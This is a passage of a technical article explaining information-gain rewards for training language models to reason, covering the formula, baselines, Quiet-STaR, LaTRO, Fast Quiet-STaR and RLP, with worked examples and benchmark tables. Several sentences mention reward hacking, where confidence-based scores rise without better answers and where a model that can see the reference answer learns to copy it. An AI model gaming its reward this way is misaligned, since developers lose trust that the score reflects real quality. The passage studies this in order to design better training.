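# Information-gain rewards: training language models to reason by comparing answers with and without reasoning

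## What the reward measures and what data it needs

An information-gain reward is a training signal for language models that write out reasoning before they answer. It compares the probability the model gives to a known text in the training data, usually the answer to a question, with and without the reasoning. The reward is positive if the reasoning raises that probability and negative if it lowers it. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce higher-scoring kinds of reasoning more often. People have to supply the known text, but they don't have to read the reasoning or judge which of two responses is better.

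A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program uses those probabilities to pick the next one. A chain of thought, or thought for short, is the text the model writes before its answer or, in some versions, before it predicts the next words of a document. Models tend to do better on mathematics and similar tasks when they write a thought first. However, as Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, raw training data rarely contain chains of thought. A textbook, for example, gives the result and perhaps a tidy solution but leaves out the side calculations. Developers therefore mostly let the model write its own thoughts and reinforce those that lead to a correct final answer. This works where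 a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but does not extend naturally to long proofs or open-ended essays.

### The formula and a worked example

Write x for the prompt, z for a thought that the model has written about it, and y for the reference answer, meaning the answer in the dataset. The information-gain reward of the thought is

r(z) = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

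The first term is the log-probability of the reference answer given the prompt and the thought. Without the subtraction, this term is the log-probability reward. The second term is the no-thought baseline, the log-probability of the same answer given only the prompt. The best-known use of the formula on ordinary text is in *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), where y is the next token of a document.

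The training program computes either term without having the model generate an answer. It places the reference answer after the prompt (and the thought, if there is one) and multiplies together the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer token in turn. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?", the reference answer is 408, and each digit is a separate token. If the model gives the three digits probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the whole answer has probability 0.10. In logarithms, the product becomes the sum −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.69 = −2.30.

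Suppose the model writes three different thoughts about this question. The probabilities below are hypothetical, but the arithmetic is general.

| Thought | Probability of 408 | Log-probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thought | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0 |
| "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68; add the two" | 0.80 | −0.22 | 2.08 |
| "The answer is 408" | 0.95 | −0.05 | 2.25 |
| "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, so 398" | 0.02 | −3.91 | −1.61 |

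The gains are in nats because they use natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains for a closely related quantity, and the same three gains are 3.00, 3.25 and −2.32 bits. A gain of 3 bits means that the thought doubled the probability of the answer three times, from 0.10 to 0.80.

The bare statement scores 0.17 nats higher than the derivation because the model only has to copy the answer from it. After the derivation, the model still has to do the last addition, which it sometimes gets wrong. The reward measures only how a thought changes the probability of y. The formula has no term for whether the steps are valid, or whether there are any, so other researchers have built separate measures for empty explanations.

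### Which supervision the reward replaces

Methods for training a model's responses differ in what someone has to supply for each prompt.

| Supervision | What the data must contain | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Responses with a person's or a model's judgement of which is better | A reward function fitted to those judgements |
| Verifier | A question and a result that a program or model can check | Whether the answer that the model samples passes the check |
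| Reference answer | A question and one good answer, of any length | The probability of that answer after the thought |
| Raw text | Any document | The probability of the document's next words after the thought |
| Nothing | Questions alone | The model's own confidence, entropy or diversity |

Information-gain rewards need either a reference answer or raw text. They remove the need for preference labels and for a verifier.

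Without a verifier, the reward depends on the exact wording of the reference answer, a drawback that Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually relies on a more lenient check. For mathematics, a program can test whether two short expressions are equivalent, so "pi" and "3.1415926" might both pass. A likelihood score instead measures the probability of one exact string. If the model's reasoning leads it to write "four hundred and eight", the probability of "408" may be low even though the reasoning was perfect. In principle one could add up the probabilities of all acceptable wordings, but listing them takes a lot of work, if it is possible at all. Tang and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning has the advantage wherever a good verifier exists. They think likelihood scores are useful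 for what they call unverifiable data, where no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answer. Their main example is the mathematical proof, because a dataset may hold thousands of good proofs even when no program can mark a new one.

The reward can also be computed on raw text, where each document's own continuation serves as the answer. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trains on web text because question-and-answer datasets take careful curation and will only ever cover some of the tasks that call for reasoning.

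Some rewards use no reference text at all, such as a reward for being confident. Kwiatkowski and colleagues summarise earlier results on these as discouraging. Such rewards generally cannot beat rewards tied to correct answers unless the untrained model already produces the right answers often enough, and they tend to end in reward hacking, where the score rises without the quality, or in a loss of diversity. The information-gain reward differs from these because it uses a reference text. In the example, a thought that makes the model very sure of 398 scores well on confidence but badly on information gain, because the reference answer is 408. The method is therefore not free of human labels, since a person wrote that answer. People provide one good response instead of judging the model's responses, and for much of the world's text somebody has already done that work.

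### From a reward to an update, and what becomes of the baseline

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each thought it might write. Policy-gradient methods sample a thought, score it, and adjust the model's weights to raise or lower the probability of the tokens in that thought. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on a multiplier called the advantage, which makes the thought more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

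The raw reward would make a poor multiplier. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so with the log-probability reward, an update from a single thought could only make that thought less likely, slightly if it was good and strongly if it was bad. Rewards also differ between prompts regardless of the thought's quality, because some answers are easier to predict. The common remedy is to sample a group of thoughts for the same prompt and subtract the group's mean reward from each thought's reward, which gives the group-relative advantage.

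GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this type, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives values for groups of five responses, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct response receives an advantage of 1.79 if it is the only correct one in its group, and 0.45 if three others are also correct. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A likelihood-based reward is less prone to this problem because two thoughts rarely give the reference answer exactly the same probability.

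Subtracting the group mean has a consequence for the information-gain reward that follows from three lines of algebra. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the log-probabilities of the answer after each thought, and let b be the no-thought baseline. The baseline depends on the prompt and the answer, and is the same for every thought in the group. Then

gain of thought i = sᵢ − b

mean gain = mean(s) − b

advantage of thought i = (sᵢ − b) − (mean(s) − b) = sᵢ − mean(s)

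Subtracting the mean cancels the baseline. In the example, subtracting the mean gain (0.91) from the three gains gives the same results as subtracting the mean log-probability (−1.40) from the three log-probabilities: 1.17 for the derivation, 1.34 for the bare statement and −2.52 for the misleading thought. Dividing by the standard deviation does not bring the baseline back, because shifting every number by the same amount leaves their spread unchanged. The baseline also cancels in the variant that Kwiatkowski and colleagues use, which subtracts the mean of only the other thoughts. Gains and log-probabilities then both give 1.76, 2.02 and −3.77.

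An information-gain reward and a plain log-probability reward produce identical updates when the program samples a group of thoughts per prompt, subtracts the group mean and does nothing else with the reward. This follows from the definitions, so it needs no experiment to support it. The update rule that Hatamizadeh and colleagues published has this form because their baseline depends only on the preceding text.

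The update can reinforce thoughts that do harm. Suppose the model in the example had already given 408 a probability of 0.97 with no thought. The gains would be −0.19, −0.02 and −3.88, so all three thoughts would do harm. The advantages would still be 1.17, 1.34 and −2.52, so the update would still reinforce the first two. Hatamizadeh and colleagues anticipate this worry and reply that shifting probability from more harmful thoughts to less harmful ones raises the expected reward, even when every reward is negative. That is correct for a choice among thoughts, but when every sample in the group contains a thought, the model can't learn to prefer writing nothing. The closest it can get is a very short thought.

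The baseline does matter once the training program treats the reward in some way that is not a plain subtraction of the group mean:

- Clipping. If the program sets negative gains to zero before it takes the mean, the rewards become 2.08, 2.25 and 0, and the advantages 0.64, 0.81 and −1.44. The same rule would turn the log-probability rewards into three zeros. The order of the steps is decisive. Zelikman and colleagues discard negative rewards, and Tang and colleagues confine the advantage to the range from −1 to 1, but both do so after subtracting an average over thoughts, when a no-thought baseline would already have cancelled.
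- Thresholds. A rule such as "keep only thoughts that do better than no thought" requires a zero point. It admits two of the three thoughts when the baseline probability is 0.10, and none when it is 0.97.
- Ratios. Dividing p(y | x, z) by p(y | x) gives 8, 9.5 and 0.2, with advantages of 2.1, 3.6 and −5.7. These are exactly ten times the advantages that the bare probabilities would give. The baseline then acts as a weight on the prompt, heavier where the model does badly without thinking, unless the program also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the weight.
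- Data filtering. No thought can gain more than −log p(y | x), which is 2.30 nats at a baseline probability of 0.10 and 0.03 nats at 0.97. A developer can use this ceiling to drop prompts on which there is nothing left to win.
- Training without a group mean. With one thought per prompt, or with an average taken across different prompts, the baseline is what corrects for the difficulty of the question. It leaves the average update unchanged, as any quantity independent of the thought does, but it can reduce the noise. In the example the mean squared reward is 5.12 for the raw log-probability, 3.99 for the gain, and 3.17 after subtraction of the group mean.

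The baseline is also useful for measurement, even when it doesn't affect the weights. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected gain equals the amount by which a thought reduces cross-entropy, the standard loss in language modelling, compared with predicting without one. Logging the average gain therefore shows whether thinking helps at all, unlike logging the average advantage, which is zero by construction.

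All of this assumes that the program treats the reward as a fixed number when it updates the weights, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues do. If gradients flowed through the baseline term, training could also increase the gain by making the model worse at answering without a thought.

### Where the gain comes from

"Information gain" is a slightly misleading name. In Shannon's theory, the information that z carries about y given x is the amount by which z reduces the uncertainty of an ideal predictor that already has x and has unlimited computing power. The model generates its thought z from only the prompt x and the sampler's random numbers, so z and the reference answer y are statistically independent given x, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues state in a proof. The thought therefore adds no Shannon information to the prompt. An ideal predictor would give 408 a probability of 1 both before and after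 the thought. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that their own objective in principle offers "no advantage over an optimal language model".

Yet the probability in the example rose from 0.10 to 0.80. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers the account that best fits this. It considers a restricted set of predictors, called a predictive family and written V. Usable information, or V-information, is the lowest expected value of −log p(y) that any member of V can reach without the side information, minus the lowest that any member can reach with it. This equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but the two can differ widely if V is limited.

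Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between Shannon information and V-information with encrypted messages. In Shannon's terms, an encrypted message whose public key is known contains everything the plain text does, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But the message is nearly useless to a reader who cannot break the code until it is decrypted. Shannon's data processing inequality holds that no computation on x can increase the information x carries about y. V-information violates this inequality, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage in machine learning, where much of the work is computing better features from existing data. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this a little more cautiously, stating that the computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

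A thought is such a computed feature. The expression "17 × 24" determines 408, much as a ciphertext determines its message. But a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it emits each token. A model that cannot do the multiplication within that limit may manage it if it first writes down the partial products, 340 and 68, and then reads them back.

The reward differs somewhat from V-information as Xu and colleagues define it. They use the best predictor in the family for each of the two conditions and require that a predictor always be free to ignore the side information, so V-information is never negative. The reward uses one model, with its current weights, in both conditions, and it scores one question at a time. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the single-instance version of V-information can be negative when the model does better by ignoring its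 input. The misleading thought, at −1.61 nats, is an example. The gain will also be large if a model predicts badly without a thought merely because training has accustomed it to having one, even though the thought may have contributed little.

Independence also matters for the bare statement, which scored highest in the table. That row shows a thought that happened to be right. A model that writes "The answer is..." without working has to guess, and if its guesses follow its no-thought probabilities, one in ten will be 408. If a wrong guess does as much damage as the misleading thought, the average gain from guessing is 0.1 × 2.25 − 0.9 × 1.61, or about −1.22 nats, against 2.08 for a model that reliably writes the derivation. With these numbers, guesses would have to be right about 96 percent of the time to match the derivation. Over many samples, the formula therefore favours working the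 answer out, provided that the thought comes from the prompt alone. If the writer of the thought can see the reference answer, the independence no longer holds, the thought can carry real Shannon information about y, and copying becomes the easiest way to get a high score.

### Thoughts as a hidden variable

A second justification for the reward starts from the probability that the model reaches the answer after thinking. Tang and colleagues treat the thought as a latent variable, an unrecorded step between the question and the answer. The probability of the answer is then an average over all the thoughts the model might write. If the three thoughts in the example are the only possible ones and are equally likely, this average, E[p], is (0.80 + 0.95 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.59, and its logarithm is −0.53.

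Training would ideally maximise log E[p], but sampled thoughts do not give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. What the log-probability reward maximises is E[log p], the average of the logarithms, and here that is −1.40. The logarithm is a concave function, meaning that its curve bends downwards, and for any such function Jensen's inequality says that the average of the values is at most the value of the average:

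E[log p(y | x, z)] ≤ log E[p(y | x, z)]

−1.40 ≤ −0.53

So raising the average log-probability reward raises a floor under the quantity of interest. Subtracting the no-thought baseline from both sides gives the version for information gain, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove: the average gain, 0.91 nats, is at most log(0.59 / 0.10), or 1.77 nats. (The notation can confuse here. Tang and colleagues write the average over thoughts as the probability of the answer given the prompt, which looks just like the no-thought baseline. In the example the one is 0.59 and the other 0.10.)

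The two sides are equal only if every thought gives the answer the same probability. Otherwise the gap between them is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first distribution is the probability that the model writes each thought, which is a third each in the example. The second is the probability of each thought given that the answer came out as 408, which is 45 percent for the derivation, 54 percent for the bare statement and 1 percent for the misleading thought. The divergence is 0.87 nats, the difference between −1.40 and −0.53. Nearly all of it comes from the misleading thought, without which the two sides would be −0.137 and −0.134. Averaging the probabilities of several sampled thoughts before taking the logarithm tightens the bound, and Tang and colleagues build their algorithm around this. In the example, averaging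 two thoughts at a time gives −0.85, and averaging more brings the figure closer to −0.53.

Tang and colleagues separate the gradient of E[log p] into two terms, which arise because the same weights generate the thought and predict the answer. The policy-gradient term changes the thoughts that the model writes. The other term raises the probability of the reference answer given whatever thought the model wrote. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), ordinary next-token training on the answer, with the thought as extra context. Without a thought, only the SFT term remains. In any method that uses both terms, a rising log-probability is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have learned to write better thoughts or may just have learned the answers.

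The reward can also be defined without the logarithm. This probability reward is p(y | x, z) itself, and its average is the chance of producing the reference answer word for word. In the example, raising the misleading thought's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 adds 0.23 nats to the average log-probability, while raising the derivation's from 0.80 to 0.82 adds 0.008. Both changes increase the average probability by the same amount. The logarithm thus puts most of the weight on cases where the model assigned the answer a very low probability, which includes almost all long answers. An answer of 100 tokens at 0.90 each has a total probability of about 0.00003. A thought that lifts every token to 0.92 brings the total to about 0.0002, a negligible change in the probability reward but a gain of 2.2 nats in the logarithmic one.

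## Early attempts on ordinary text: Quiet-STaR and Reasoning Advantage

Quiet-STaR, the better known of two 2024 attempts to reward reasoning on ordinary text, builds on STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method for question-and-answer data that Eric Zelikman and three co-authors published in 2022. In STaR, a few worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write a thought before its answer. The model then attempts every question in a dataset. The developers train it only on the thoughts that ended in the correct answer, then repeat the process. Over several rounds, the model solves increasingly difficult questions.

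STaR's score is all or nothing. A thought that raises the probability of 408 from 0.02 to 0.40 usually scores zero, because the model still writes a different answer 60% of the time. The score also requires an answer to check, and a typical web page has no question and no point where an answer begins. Training on such text required replacing the check with a probability and deciding where in the text the model should stop and think.

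### Probabilities in place of right answers

Two relatives of Quiet-STaR, TRICE and LaTRO, still use questions and change only the score. Both treat the thought as a latent variable. TRICE (Hoffman, Phan and colleagues, 2023) samples several thoughts per question. Zelikman and colleagues describe it as maximising the marginal likelihood of the correct answer, the average over thoughts written above as E[p].

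LaTRO maximises the lower bound E[log p] instead. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners*, give each thought the reward

r(z) = log p(y | x, z) − β log [π(z | x) / π₀(z | x)]

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the current model writes the thought, and π₀(z | x) is the same probability for the model before training. The second term keeps the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The program samples 16 thoughts per question, subtracts from each reward the mean of the other 15, and adds the SFT term for the reference answer. A no-thought baseline would cancel in that subtraction, so an information-gain reward with the same penalty would give the same update as LaTRO.

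Chen and colleagues tested LaTRO on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, using three small models that other developers had already trained to follow instructions. The figures are the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly when it wrote out its reasoning.

| Model | Before training | SFT on written solutions | LaTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.9 | 75.8 | 87.6 |
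| Mistral 7B | 47.8 | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.1 |

The comparison with SFT is the impressive one because the SFT models learned from the dataset's worked solutions, while LaTRO used only the final answers. The gains over the starting models are probably a little inflated because, for both training methods, Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) that scored best on the test questions. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice set, LaTRO gained only about one point on average. The researchers suspect that the models already answered those questions well enough that better reasoning could add little.

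### How Quiet-STaR works

Quiet-STaR trains a model on ordinary text, without questions. The model writes a short thought after every token of a document and uses it to predict the text that comes next. Training makes thoughts that lead to better predictions more likely.

Writing a thought at every position would be far too slow if the program handled the positions one at a time. Zelikman and colleagues instead generate all the thoughts in parallel. One pass of a language model over a text predicts the next token at every position, not only at the end, so the program can sample a token at every position at once. For "the cat sat", it might draw "orange" after "the", "saw" after "the cat" and "down" after "the cat sat". Each token is a plausible continuation of its own prefix, but the three make no sense in a row. To extend them separately, the program lets each new token draw only on the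 document up to that position and the earlier tokens of the same thought. Each further pass adds one token to every thought. Training used excerpts of 256 tokens, so 16 passes produce 256 thoughts of 16 tokens each, or 4,096 tokens of thought. Sampling a second thought at each position doubles that.

Quiet-STaR adds two tokens to mark where a thought starts and ends. The model has never seen them, so their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) start as copies of the embedding for the em dash, which often marks a pause in ordinary writing. The program multiplies the gradients of these embeddings by 100 so that they adapt quickly. It also inserts the end token after a fixed number of steps, so the model can't lengthen, shorten or skip a thought. Thoughts therefore could not have become shorter during training, even if shorter ones had scored better.

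At first the thoughts do harm. A pretrained model has never had to predict a web page with a stray fragment of its own writing in the middle, and the interruption makes its predictions worse. Zelikman and colleagues therefore add a mixing head, a small neural network that reads the model's internal state before and after the thought and outputs a single weight. The final prediction is a blend of the prediction without the thought and the prediction with it. Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, write the blend as

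log p_talk = w log p_base + (1 − w) log p_thought

where w is the weight on the no-thought prediction. Subtracting log p_base from both sides shows what the blend does to the information gain:

log p_talk − log p_base = (1 − w)(log p_thought − log p_base)

The blended prediction receives only a fraction 1 − w of the gain. In the multiplication example, where the derivation gained 2.08 nats, a weight of 0.75 would leave 0.52. If the mixing head ignores the thought, even a perfect thought gets no reward, and the model gets no signal to write more like it. Zelikman and colleagues identify this dependence on the mixing head as a main source of instability, because the head is itself still learning from the thoughts. Results were worse when they removed the mixing head and made the model predict from the thought alone. The model quickly learned to ignore the thought, and its performance on other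 tasks did not improve.

The score covers several tokens of the document after each thought, whereas ordinary language modelling scores only the next one. The next word often depends on phrasing, and Zelikman and colleagues wanted the reward to depend on the content that follows. The score is computed by teacher forcing, using the blended prediction. In an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, scoring more than one token ahead added 0.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Scoring more than two tokens ahead didn't improve either result, although the thoughts seemed more coherent to the researchers.

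### A comparison among thoughts

The reward for a thought is

r = log p_talk(next tokens, given this thought) − log p̄_talk(next tokens)

and p̄_talk is the average over all the thoughts sampled at the same position. Quiet-STaR thus compares a thought with its siblings and not with silence. The no-thought prediction enters only as an ingredient of the blend. (The bar could mean an average of probabilities or of log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues take it as the latter, which makes r the group-relative advantage. Averaging the probabilities first would change the three advantages in the multiplication example to 0.30, 0.48 and −3.38.)

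Zelikman and colleagues also tried scoring each thought by the difference between the loss with it and the loss without it, which is effectively an information-gain reward. They found this a strong baseline, but sampling several thoughts and comparing them did better, by roughly 0.5 points on GSM8K and 3 points on CommonsenseQA. Sampling a third and fourth thought per position added at most another 0.3 points. The direction of these results is consistent with the benefit coming from the lower noise of a group mean. RLP later returned to the no-thought baseline on raw text.

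Quiet-STaR then discards every negative reward. Zelikman and colleagues found that this made training more stable, though they concede that it may introduce some bias. Under the formula, the discarded thoughts are those that make the future text less likely than the average thought does, although an overview of the method describes them simply as thoughts that make it less likely. With two thoughts per position, one is almost always above the average and the other below it. Training therefore reinforces the better thought even if both do harm, and the worse one is not penalized. The mixing head limits the damage to the predictions because it can give a harmful thought less weight, but it does not change which thought is reinforced. Where a thought hardly matters, as at most positions in a web page, the two scores are nearly the same and the update is tiny.

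Besides this reward, training includes an ordinary next-token loss on the same documents. This loss trains the mixing head and maintains the underlying model's ability to predict text. As with the SFT term, any improvement may therefore come partly from the thoughts and partly from the extra training on the documents.

### Results on Mistral 7B

All the experiments start from the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Zelikman and colleagues trained it mostly on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, which they expected to contain many tokens that benefit from reasoning, and separately on C4, a more general web corpus. They tested the model on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA without training it on either dataset or including worked examples in the prompt.

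| Training text | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| C4 | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |

Scores rose with the length of the thoughts used in training, but in several longer runs they later fell. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the fall to the thoughts changing their role over time, since nothing in the training ties them to these tests.

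The GSM8K figures are low because the model had to answer immediately, with only its short internal thoughts to help. The base model scored much higher, 40.6 percent, when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step and took the majority answer of eight attempts. With Quiet-STaR's silent thoughts added to the visible reasoning, the score was 47.7 percent. The test used only 128 questions, so the difference is nine questions and is suggestive at best.

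Zelikman and colleagues calculate the direct scores as the probability of the correct answer among the permitted ones, such as the letters A to E. Huang and colleagues follow the same protocol and define accuracy as the probability of the right answer divided by the total for all candidates. Such a score can rise because the model has become surer of answers it already favoured. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, Mistral 7B scores 45.9 before the additional training on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. Random guessing would score 50, so training may have helped partly by making the model familiar with the expected form of answer.

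Quiet-STaR's thoughts barely improved prediction when averaged over all tokens. Most tokens were no easier to predict, but a small fraction of difficult ones became much easier. Zelikman and colleagues had expected this, since someone who has read "the person is run-" doesn't need to think to supply "ing". The thoughts often helped where the model could benefit from recalling something, such as the name of the theorem that applies or the start of the next step in a proof. In one document about magnesium nitride, the model began to write out the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen in its thought, which made it easier to predict that the procedure starts by heating the metal.

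Other useful thoughts were drafts of the continuation. Before a sentence that calls one half of a proof the "trickiest for students", the model wrote that this half tended "to be the more difficult". This is more guessing ahead than reasoning, and it is closer to the bare statement in the multiplication example than to the derivation. Guesses and derivations earn reward in the same way. A thought of about a dozen tokens also has little room for a derivation.

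The gains might come from the additional computation, whatever the thoughts contain. Goyal and colleagues (2023) had earlier given a model a "pause" token, which adds processing time but carries no content. Zelikman and colleagues report that fine-tuning with pauses raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA only from 26.9 to 28.8 percent and lowered it on GSM8K. This suggests that the words in the thoughts matter, though the pause experiment also differed from Quiet-STaR in that Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned on the tests' own training data.

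### The cost, and a version without thoughts

A model trained with Quiet-STaR still writes a thought before every token when people use it, which slows it down. Huang and colleagues found that, for a 256-token prompt on a single processor, 16-token thoughts increase the time Mistral 7B takes to produce its first word from 0.028 to 0.738 seconds, a factor of about 26. Generating 128 tokens takes 52.7 seconds instead of 3.2. Zelikman and colleagues see an advantage in the overhead, because there was no general way to use more computation to improve next-token prediction. They propose predicting in advance where a thought will help so that the model can skip the rest, but their own version doesn't do this.

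Training, by contrast, is brief. When Huang and colleagues repeated it, the GSM8K score peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Each step uses eight 256-token excerpts, so 100 steps cover roughly 200,000 tokens, about the length of two novels. A model can't learn much mathematics from so little text, so the training more likely taught Mistral to use abilities it already had, or to answer in the required form.

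Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the compute the thoughts required. They first trained with 16-token thoughts, then shortened them to 12 tokens and then 8, training for 50 more steps at each length. In the last stage, they removed the thoughts entirely. The average accuracies below are for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, PIQA and SIQA, a test of social common sense.

| Version | Thought tokens | Seconds to first token | GSM8K | Average |
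|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0.028 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 0.738 | 9.8 | 39.2 |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.305 | 7.2 | 34.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.305 | 9.8 | 41.7 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, last stage | None | 0.028 | 9.6 | 41.0 |

The second row independently confirms the original result. The last row complicates it, because a model that writes no thoughts does better than Quiet-STaR with 16-token thoughts and runs at the speed of the original Mistral. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, Quiet-STaR raised the average from 48.7 to 57.5, and the version without thoughts achieved about two thirds of that gain, reaching 54.4.

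Huang and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised its reasoning. They may be right, since the results were worse when they started the last stage from the original Mistral, skipping the training with thoughts. But their main comparison is with the original Mistral, and their table doesn't include a Mistral trained only on the same web pages for the same number of steps. Zelikman and colleagues did include such a control, and report that a model that thinks predicts difficult tokens better than one trained plainly on the same text. Such a control would be most useful for the version that no longer thinks.

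The reward in the last stage is the log-probability that the new model gives a token without thinking, minus the log-probability that Fast Quiet-STaR gives it after a thought. This is an information gain with its sign reversed. The printed update multiplies this reward by the gradient for the document's own token. Taken literally, that would lower the probability of the correct token wherever the new model gives it a lower probability than Fast Quiet-STaR does, when training should raise it. Huang and colleagues do not discuss this, so the source of the improvement remains uncertain.

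### Reasoning Advantage

By late 2024, there was a working method for thinking on raw text, and its inventors had chosen its reward partly because it was stable. In *On Reward Functions for Self-Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Supervised Datasets (Abridged Version)*, Foster, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) made their main question which reward function would suit learning to reason during general pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large bodies of unsorted text. They were drawn to what they call "compute-only scaling". If raw text is enough, developers could improve a model's reasoning by using more computation, without collecting more questions and answers.

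Foster and colleagues ran experiments to compare how reward functions affect the reasoning a model learns and where in a text they reward it. Where to reward reasoning is hardly an issue with exam questions, since the thought belongs between question and answer, but it is central on a web page. Quiet-STaR's thoughts made no difference to most tokens, so a reward for ordinary text has to single out the few places where thinking helps. A function that also rewards thinking elsewhere will mostly reinforce noise.

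They derived their own reward, Reasoning Advantage, from these comparisons. They report that it helps a model improve its own reasoning on free-form question-and-answer data, where the answers have no fixed structure and a program would struggle to check them. STaR can't do this because it has to recognise a correct answer, but training this way still relies on a dataset of questions.

Foster and colleagues also tried Reasoning Advantage on general text, using offline reinforcement learning. In offline training the model learns from a fixed set of thoughts collected beforehand, while an online method keeps sampling new ones from the model as it changes. Offline training takes less compute, but it can only choose among thoughts already in the set. If good thoughts are rare there, even an ideal reward has little to reinforce. After this attempt, they advised later work to use more powerful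 optimisation algorithms, possibly online ones that explore the space of thoughts better. *On Reward Functions For Self-Improving General-Purpose Reasoning*, another version of the same study, ends with the same advice. The problem they point to is finding good thoughts, which a better reward formula would not solve.

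## RLP: information gain as a pretraining reward

RLP, short for Reinforcement Learning Pre-training, applies the information-gain formula to ordinary text more directly than either of the 2024 attempts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, released it in autumn 2025 and presented it at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. RLP goes back to comparing each thought with no thought, whereas Quiet-STaR compared it with other thoughts. RLP is also an online method, as Foster and colleagues had suggested for later work, and it allows much longer thoughts, up to 2,048 tokens in the standard setting.

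Developers normally train a model on trillions of tokens of text and teach it to reason only at the end. Hatamizadeh and colleagues wanted the model to practise reasoning while it was still learning from raw text, so that later training could build on that practice.

### One training step

The program draws a document and picks one position in it at random. Write x for the text before that position, y for the token that actually comes next, and z for a thought. The model reads x along with an instruction to think briefly about what should follow and then continue in the same style. It needs some such instruction because it starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. It writes 16 thoughts, and the program then takes these steps:

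1. It scores the true token after each thought: sᵢ = log p(y | x, zᵢ).
2. It scores the same token with a second copy of the model, which receives no thought: b = log q(y | x).
3. It subtracts one from the other to get the reward: rᵢ = sᵢ − b.
4. It computes the advantage: Aᵢ = (16/15) × (rᵢ − mean(r)).
5. It makes the tokens of a thought more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.
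6. It moves the copy slightly towards the model: φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ.

Here θ stands for the model's weights and φ for the copy's. The two start out identical, but the copy then trails behind because each step closes only a thousandth of the distance between them. This kind of copy is called an exponential moving average, or EMA. The mean includes each thought's own reward, and the factor 16/15 corrects for this, so that the advantage equals the thought's reward minus the mean reward of the other 15 thoughts.

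On their project page, Hatamizadeh and colleagues illustrate the reward with a sentence about how plants, algae and bacteria make food, whose next word is "sunlight". In its thought, the model notes that the process relies on energy from the sun and ends by naming "sunlight" as the most likely token. If this raised the word's probability from 0.20 to 0.90 (hypothetical figures), the gain would be 1.50 nats. Naming the word is legitimate because the model writes the thought without seeing the token.

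Step 5 includes a common safeguard against changing a token's probability too much. For each token of a thought, the program divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it, which gives a ratio ρ. It then maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A, where clip(ρ) keeps the ratio within a narrow band around 1. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, the program stops pushing it further. The program also averages over the tokens of each thought so that long thoughts don't automatically carry more weight than short ones.

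The update applies only to the thought tokens. RLP keeps the policy-gradient term but drops the SFT term, and it has no ordinary next-token loss. (Hatamizadeh and colleagues mention interleaving RLP with standard likelihood training in their introduction, but their method section and algorithm exclude it.) The documents therefore affect the weights only by determining which thoughts RLP reinforces. This removes an ambiguity in Quiet-STaR, whose gains could have come partly from extra training on the web pages. Thinking and predicting are still not fully separate, because both use the same weights, so an update that changes the thoughts can also change the predictions.

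### What a positive gain means

Let p* be the true distribution of the next token in the data. The cross-entropy of a predictor is the average of −log(probability) that it gives to tokens drawn from p*. The cross-entropy result mentioned earlier holds for any fixed context and thought:

E[r(z)] = CE(p*, q without the thought) − CE(p*, p with the thought)

The result follows because the expected difference between two log-probabilities is the difference between their expected values, and each expected log-probability is a negative cross-entropy. It also extends to whole documents, where the average of these expected gains over all positions equals the reduction in loss per token.

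However, the comparison is with an older version of the model, so the reward measures two things at once:

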